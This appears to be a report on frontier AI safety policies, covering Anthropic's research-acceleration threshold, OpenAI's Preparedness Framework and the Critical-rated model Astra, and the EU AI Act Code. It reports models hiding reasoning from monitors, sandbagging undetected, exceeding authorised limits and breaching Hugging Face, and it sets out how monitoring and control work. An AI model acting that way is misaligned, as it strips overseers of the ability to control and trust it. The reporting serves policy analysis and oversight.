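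For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it plans to extend its own existing protections. This is the clearest example of the gap between what Anthropic thinks would be safe and what it has promised.

### What it means to double the pace of research

Anthropic has had to rewrite the research-speed test repeatedly. In version 3.0, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. That could mean doubling either the capabilities gained or researchers' output. Since version 3.1, it has meant only doubling the capabilities gained. If models normally improve ninefold in effective compute in a year, doubling the pace means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

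To meet the threshold under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without it, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the change, and further acceleration must seem likely. If AI tools kept progress constant when it would otherwise have fallen to half its old speed as easy ideas ran out, AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made this explicit because it wants to detect AI improving itself at a growing rate, and a constant rate could continue without accelerating.

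The lower 2025 threshold, a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job, has no direct equivalent in the table. Anthropic says earlier and easier thresholds may be sensible, but it hasn't set any.

### What the model reports and METR found

METR (2026) carried out the first outside review in May 2026. It examined the section on automated research in the first Risk Report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey on the use of its models, but the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

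By late summer the estimates were close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported acceleration of less than a factor of two. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which leaves open whether progress had doubled. In late October Anthropic still said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

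METR then spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The result depended on models that Anthropic had not released, so an outsider with only public information could have missed it.

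Staff using the best internal model also said they were about 12 times as productive, but this is much weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews. If the figure were accurate, something other than researchers' output would have to be limiting progress to about twice its old pace.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration,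 according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That danger is real, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. METR's independent verdict is more credible than Anthropic's alone, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

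The day after the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

### Over the threshold without a pause

Anthropic answered within the week. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market flotation, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models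 it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Allowing for expectations makes sense, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. Such a delay is a serious problem for any policy that relies on noticing a threshold before passing it.

The 2025 wording would have required Anthropic to stop unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 requires it to pursue the measures in the table's last row and report on them. Anthropic has finished one related goal early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by 6 October it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters and compared the system with the outsiders it pays to look for such jailbreaks.

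It is less clear whether the stricter procedures now apply. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that crosses the research threshold. The company has said that its rate of progress crosses this threshold but its newest model does not. Under a literal reading of the policy, Anthropic could therefore be over the threshold without having a highly capable model. Anthropic should resolve this by treating its next report as subject to the stricter procedures.

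Critics made their case again in a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking, published on 18 November, the day before the company went public and raised more than $81 billion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require measures that the company no longer promises to take alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require outside audits and evaluators working inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could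 not be built safely, but he names no test result that would convince him of this.

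## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its policy in December 2023, as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and rewrote it in April 2025. The policy has a level at which OpenAI says it will halt development, and one of its models reached that level in September 2026. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, let the company continue when it said in November 2026 that it had crossed its research threshold.

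### Three tracked dangers

Under the rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for three abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research, which it calls self-improvement. It chose them using five criteria. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way it could lead to harm. That harm must be severe, go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would fall short.

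OpenAI also studies five dangers for which it has set no thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what a model might do by itself: carry out a long attack without direction, copy itself and survive, undermine its safeguards, or deliberately do badly on tests ("sandbagging").

### High and Critical

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

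| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
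| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The fivefold speed-up in the last entry is much more demanding than the doubling in Anthropic's research threshold.

A model rated High needs strong security while OpenAI develops it. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity must also have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale.

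OpenAI will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This wording alone would let OpenAI resume development before it had built the safeguards. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. Together, the two passages mean that OpenAI should stop, write down a standard, meet it and then continue. However, OpenAI described example safeguards only for the High level. It left the Critical standard for later and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

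### From a test to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets a score in advance that indicates a model may have reached a capability threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, and it treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for slower tests such as laboratory trials.

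If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, which covers safeguards. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and estimate the risk that remains. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model resists their tricks, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk that the model itself is misaligned, OpenAI can argue, for instance, that it reliably follows instructions or lacks the access it would need to do damage.

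The advisory group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting them. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse decisions. Nobody outside the company has a vote, and OpenAI does not quantify how much risk remains once it has been "sufficiently" minimised.

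### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

This exception is narrower than Anthropic's current one because it requires someone else to have actually released a dangerous model, and because the public would know that OpenAI had used it. The other conditions are easier to meet than they look, since a second dangerous model may add little to the total risk once one is on the market, and OpenAI could easily be more careful than a company with no safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the exception in its announcements about Astra, the model that reached Critical.

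### What changed between versions

According to AGORA's summary, the 2023 version had four levels, from Low to Critical, and limited release or development based on a model's level. It also covered persuasion, nuclear weapons and a broad category called model autonomy. To judge whether safeguards worked, OpenAI reran the capability tests on the model with them in place. The company later called this approach flawed, and in 2025 replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard.

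In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said the two remaining levels were clearer because each leads to specific duties. The critical post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* conceded that the Low and Medium levels had little effect by then, since everyone accepted the release of Medium models. Its author still regretted losing them, because four levels made it easier to describe how dangerous a model was and how fast that was changing.

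The removal of persuasion from the framework mattered more. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and called for solutions across society. It would rely instead on its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

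OpenAI addressed persuasion again in 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, lists the document with a date of 28 May. It covers "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI calls its approach to that exploratory. It also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and has no exception for competitors. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

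*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes the 2025 version as an improvement. It says the framework deals more sensibly with how tests and safeguards fit together, and finally takes seriously the danger from misaligned models inside the company. But it also says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI has not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

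### The first High models

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI explained how it would strengthen safeguards and bring in outside experts. The next month it classified ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as High in biology. This was a precaution, like Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

OpenAI still rates its models in biology this way, as the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. One test covers practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print, and its threshold is an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, mostly because it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests and stayed at High. It did not reach the threshold on any of the four newer tests for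 Critical. OpenAI set those newer thresholds partly by consulting 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

OpenAI explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it had begun to plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, and seven months later it had a model at the Critical level.

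### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score may overstate its ability, because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

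The stronger evidence came from experts who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had an attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

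On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It could have argued that the model didn't meet the definition, which mentions "many" well-protected critical systems, because its experts had described successes against one browser and one operating system. The outside testing company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was right not to wait for more evidence, given how much tests can miss.

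### The framework and what OpenAI did

| What the 2025 framework says | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| It expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Said on 18 August that it would revise the framework; used the 2025 definition on 1 September |
| Halt development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls; continued work that did |
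| Apply safeguards during development | Isolated test systems, encrypted copies of the model, monitored every use of Astra with tools |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Added refusal training, filters and monitoring; restricted advanced cyber functions |
| Publish test results and safeguards | Published a system card on the day of release |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring Astra inside the company added about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covered. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful detectors, and the most serious alerts go to staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra breached the AI company Hugging Face, which also led to some of the security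 work and a two-week pause in training.

The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reported that the release began on 3 September with selected customers. OpenAI first gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for working demonstrations of an attack under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent, but an attacker who took over a defender's account could use them too.

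OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Whether the release met the text

OpenAI missed the first item in the table. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it mentioned no new version. The item's wording, "We expect", is not quite a promise, but its purpose was to settle the rules for a Critical model before OpenAI had one, and OpenAI ended up writing them after it had built the model.

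Whether OpenAI halted development as required depends on how one reads "specified". OpenAI's best argument is that it had a list of stricter controls on 7 August and paused all work that did not meet them, so the rest could continue. But on 18 August it said that it had spent the past weeks defining its security requirements, had started to implement them, and needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that the response to a Critical model was "not yet specified", and outsiders still have no published Critical standard to compare the controls with. On the more natural reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard, but some work continued throughout.

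The release is harder to fault under the framework's text, which requires only that OpenAI find the remaining risk small enough. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Evidence supported this decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Repeated attempts could still get past the model's refusals, but OpenAI also filters requests and answers and checks suspicious accounts. Four private companies attacked the whole system with more information than a customer would have, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find some jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them.

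The safeguards against Astra's own misbehaviour are less complete. The monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops it. For some customers who use OpenAI's API, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the task.

OpenAI's main argument here is that Astra behaves better than Sol. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left open a tempting route into the surrounding systems. Sol tried that route in 56% of tests and Astra in none. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* mostly accepts what OpenAI says about Astra's abilities, but argues that several of the company's claims about alignment are unjustified and that some of the better behaviour may be a warning sign. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, which now says that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra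 is reliable in other settings, and that the results should be read alongside evidence that it can recognise tests.

### Reasoning that reveals less

On the day of release, OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, and it could also deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. The UK AI Security Institute separately found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model actually does so.

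OpenAI responds that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals complicated reasoning in innocent-looking text. These findings are reassuring about Astra's tendencies, but the framework relies on monitoring when those tendencies turn out to be worse than expected.

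The finding also weakens some of the other evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor relies partly on the model's reasoning, and that reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could reflect missed cases. Low capability scores are open to a similar doubt. OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement partly because it solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, below the threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to allow for sandbagging in such results, but that is difficult if it cannot tell when sandbagging occurs.

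### The next model and safety cases

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented the model's ability to stay within those limits as one of Astra's main improvements.

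The two thresholds would not have caught the difference, because they measure what a model can do, and a successor that is equally capable but less obedient crosses no new threshold. The relevant part of the framework is the report on safeguards, where OpenAI has to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. That argument is much harder to make for a model that exceeds its authority in tests, so the framework should lead OpenAI to hold such a model back.

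OpenAI has also proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs can continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The proposal would reverse the order of the 2025 framework, under which training continues until a model reaches Critical or seems likely to. The requirement would also apply before anyone knew what the finished model could do, which would have helped with Astra. Someone would still have to judge whether each safety case was good enough, and under OpenAI's 2025 rules its chief executive makes that decision.

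## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but since August 2026 a European regulator has been able to demand the company's evidence and, as a last resort, take the model off the EU market. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides this power. It sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developers are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

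The law states these duties in only a few lines. Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

The duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it comes from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. This definition adjusts as the most advanced models improve, but it gives lawyers little help in deciding whether the rules cover a particular model.

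Article 51 therefore establishes a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Developers normally know their computing budget before they start training, so they may have to give notice before the model exists.

With the notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The argument might succeed if the developer used a lot of compute on a technique that failed, leaving the model far behind the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, all the duties apply.

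The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users. This power will probably become more important as smaller models become more capable. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped score the companies' policies at the time of the Bletchley summit.

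So far the greater worry has been that the threshold will cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, explore capability-based ones, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the figure without a new law.

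### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks designed to expose its weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

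These duties come on top of Article 53, which requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative within it. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Article 53 duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

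Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how soon "without undue delay" is. The Code of Practice, drafted by thirteen independent experts, is meant to settle such questions. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the safety and security chapter is specific to systemic-risk models.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to meet the Act's duties either way. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reports that the Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August 2025 as an official way to show compliance. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. Any fine would be for breaking the Act, but a signatory that ignored the Code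 would lose its best argument that it had complied. This gives the promises in the Code much more force than those made in Seoul.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, with no explanation for the difference. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from building the most capable models, so the safety chapter hardly matters to them.

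xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, and has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code was too restrictive and that Europe was heading "down the wrong path". No Chinese company was on the first list.

Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. It avoids the Code's deadlines and detailed paperwork, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out that companies outside the Code don't get the legal certainty that signatories do.

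### Writing the framework and finding the risks

Under the safety chapter, a developer starts with a safety framework, as it would under the Seoul commitments. The framework has to describe when the developer will run quick tests during a model's life, which levels of risk it recognises, what safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. It also has to forecast when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The forecast is meant to give the developer and its regulator more notice than OpenAI had with Astra.

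At least once a year after release, the developer checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it, and records any lapses. The simplest way to satisfy the rules on responsibility includes having risk monitored by a senior executive who does not run research or products, which would be a bigger change at many companies than another round of tests.

Next, the developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four:

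| Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to direct, change or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself |
| Cyber offence | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

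The developer also has to look for other risks, such as those to democratic processes or the environment, and write scenarios for how each could cause harm. Companies therefore have less freedom to choose which risks to address than they had after the Seoul summit. For example, OpenAI covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but not in its Preparedness Framework.

### Testing and outside evaluators

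The developer then analyses each risk, using tests, published research, expert interviews and monitoring of models already in use. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as someone who might realistically misuse it would. They need suitable access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, with 20 business days described in the chapter as appropriate for most risks and methods. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

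The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so the Code does not require the numerical risk estimates that Stelling and colleagues found missing from companies' frameworks.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They cannot depend on the developer financially, and the developer cannot store or analyse their test runs without their permission. One exception is for a developer that searched for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

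A developer can also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must know of no other reason why it would be materially riskier. This is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, so neither model may have gone through the full procedure. A new frontier model is unlikely to qualify for this exception, since it will normally score higher than its predecessors.

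After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It cannot retaliate against them for what they publish, provided they follow rules such as not misusing personal data, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These requirements improve on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

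### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, the developer defines measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer explains how it uses these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a margin for error.

Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

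The Code, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, makes no exception for competitors' behaviour, unlike the two companies' own policies. Each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, so either could try to take competitors' behaviour into account there, but it would have to justify that to the AI Office.

Developers may also choose their own safeguards, provided these withstand attacks. The chapter suggests common safeguards such as filters, refusal training and gradual access. It is more specific about security: developers must protect unreleased weights with measures such as encryption, a register of every copy, background checks on staff with access, and sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

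Developers must plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no state backing. That is a fairly low standard for protecting a file that may be worth billions, but developers must still also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect. The security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

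### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's output from each test, and the limits of the safeguards. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

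| Document | To the AI Office | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | In full, within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model Report | By release, with only the redactions that national security law requires | A summary, on the same condition |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approval; at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | A summary of the update, on the same condition |
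| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days at first | Nothing |
| Detailed records of design, tests and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years | Nothing |

Companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the public summaries. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

Under the Code, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. If only the developer's own staff use the model, the developer must run quick tests and keep the risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to send a report. Regulators therefore learn the most about a model when it goes on the market, although the developer may have been using it internally for months.

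### Reporting incidents

When a model has directly or indirectly led to a serious incident, the time limit depends on the harm:

| What happened | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

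The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore have more time to report than a careful one, because it finds out later. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. If the incident continues, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. The final report must analyse the root cause and is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

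A developer does not have to file an incident report when a model tries to break out of its sandbox and fails, but should take such near misses into account in its risk assessment.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans its first model above the threshold. The model will have 500 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times the threshold. If the company approves the training run on 1 February 2027 and takes as long as the rules allow, its calendar looks like this:

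| Date | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Notify the Commission | Two weeks after it knew the model would pass the threshold |
| 15 March | Approve the framework | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 March | Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval |
| 5–30 July | Outside evaluators test the model | 20 business days |
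| 1 September | Release the model and file the Model Report | Report due by release |
| 22 September | File the full report, if only an interim one was ready | 15 business days after release |

During training, the company runs quick automated tests each time the compute used doubles. In June, these tests show that the model has become much better at hacking, so the company brings forward its full cyber assessment. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the next risk level if it can break into a well-defended mock network in half its attempts. To leave a margin, the company must act when the success rate reaches 35%.

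The company's own testers get a success rate of 28%. The outside evaluators, who build better tools for the model, get 41%. The company cannot average the two figures, because it has to use the best available methods to bring out the model's abilities. It adds filters, restricts the hacking functions to vetted customers and has both teams attack the new safeguards in August. It waits until these steps are complete before deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

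If the paperwork isn't finished by 1 September, the company can still release the model, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. But the interim report must already contain the full justification for the release, so the company can use the extra three weeks only to finish the documentation.

On 4 October the company learns that a customer has used the model to break into a hospital's network. It must send the AI Office a first report by 9 October, or by 6 October if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations. It must also reconsider the Model Report, because the restrictions on hacking functions were part of its case for release. In November the company sells a smaller version that scores lower on every relevant benchmark. If the larger model's risks still look acceptable after the attack, the company can use that model as the reference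 for the smaller one and skip a new outside evaluation.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that it did not postpone the power to fine model developers.

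Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the Commission's new powers the day after they took effect. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a large sum but probably less of a threat than losing access to the European market.

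The Commission used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

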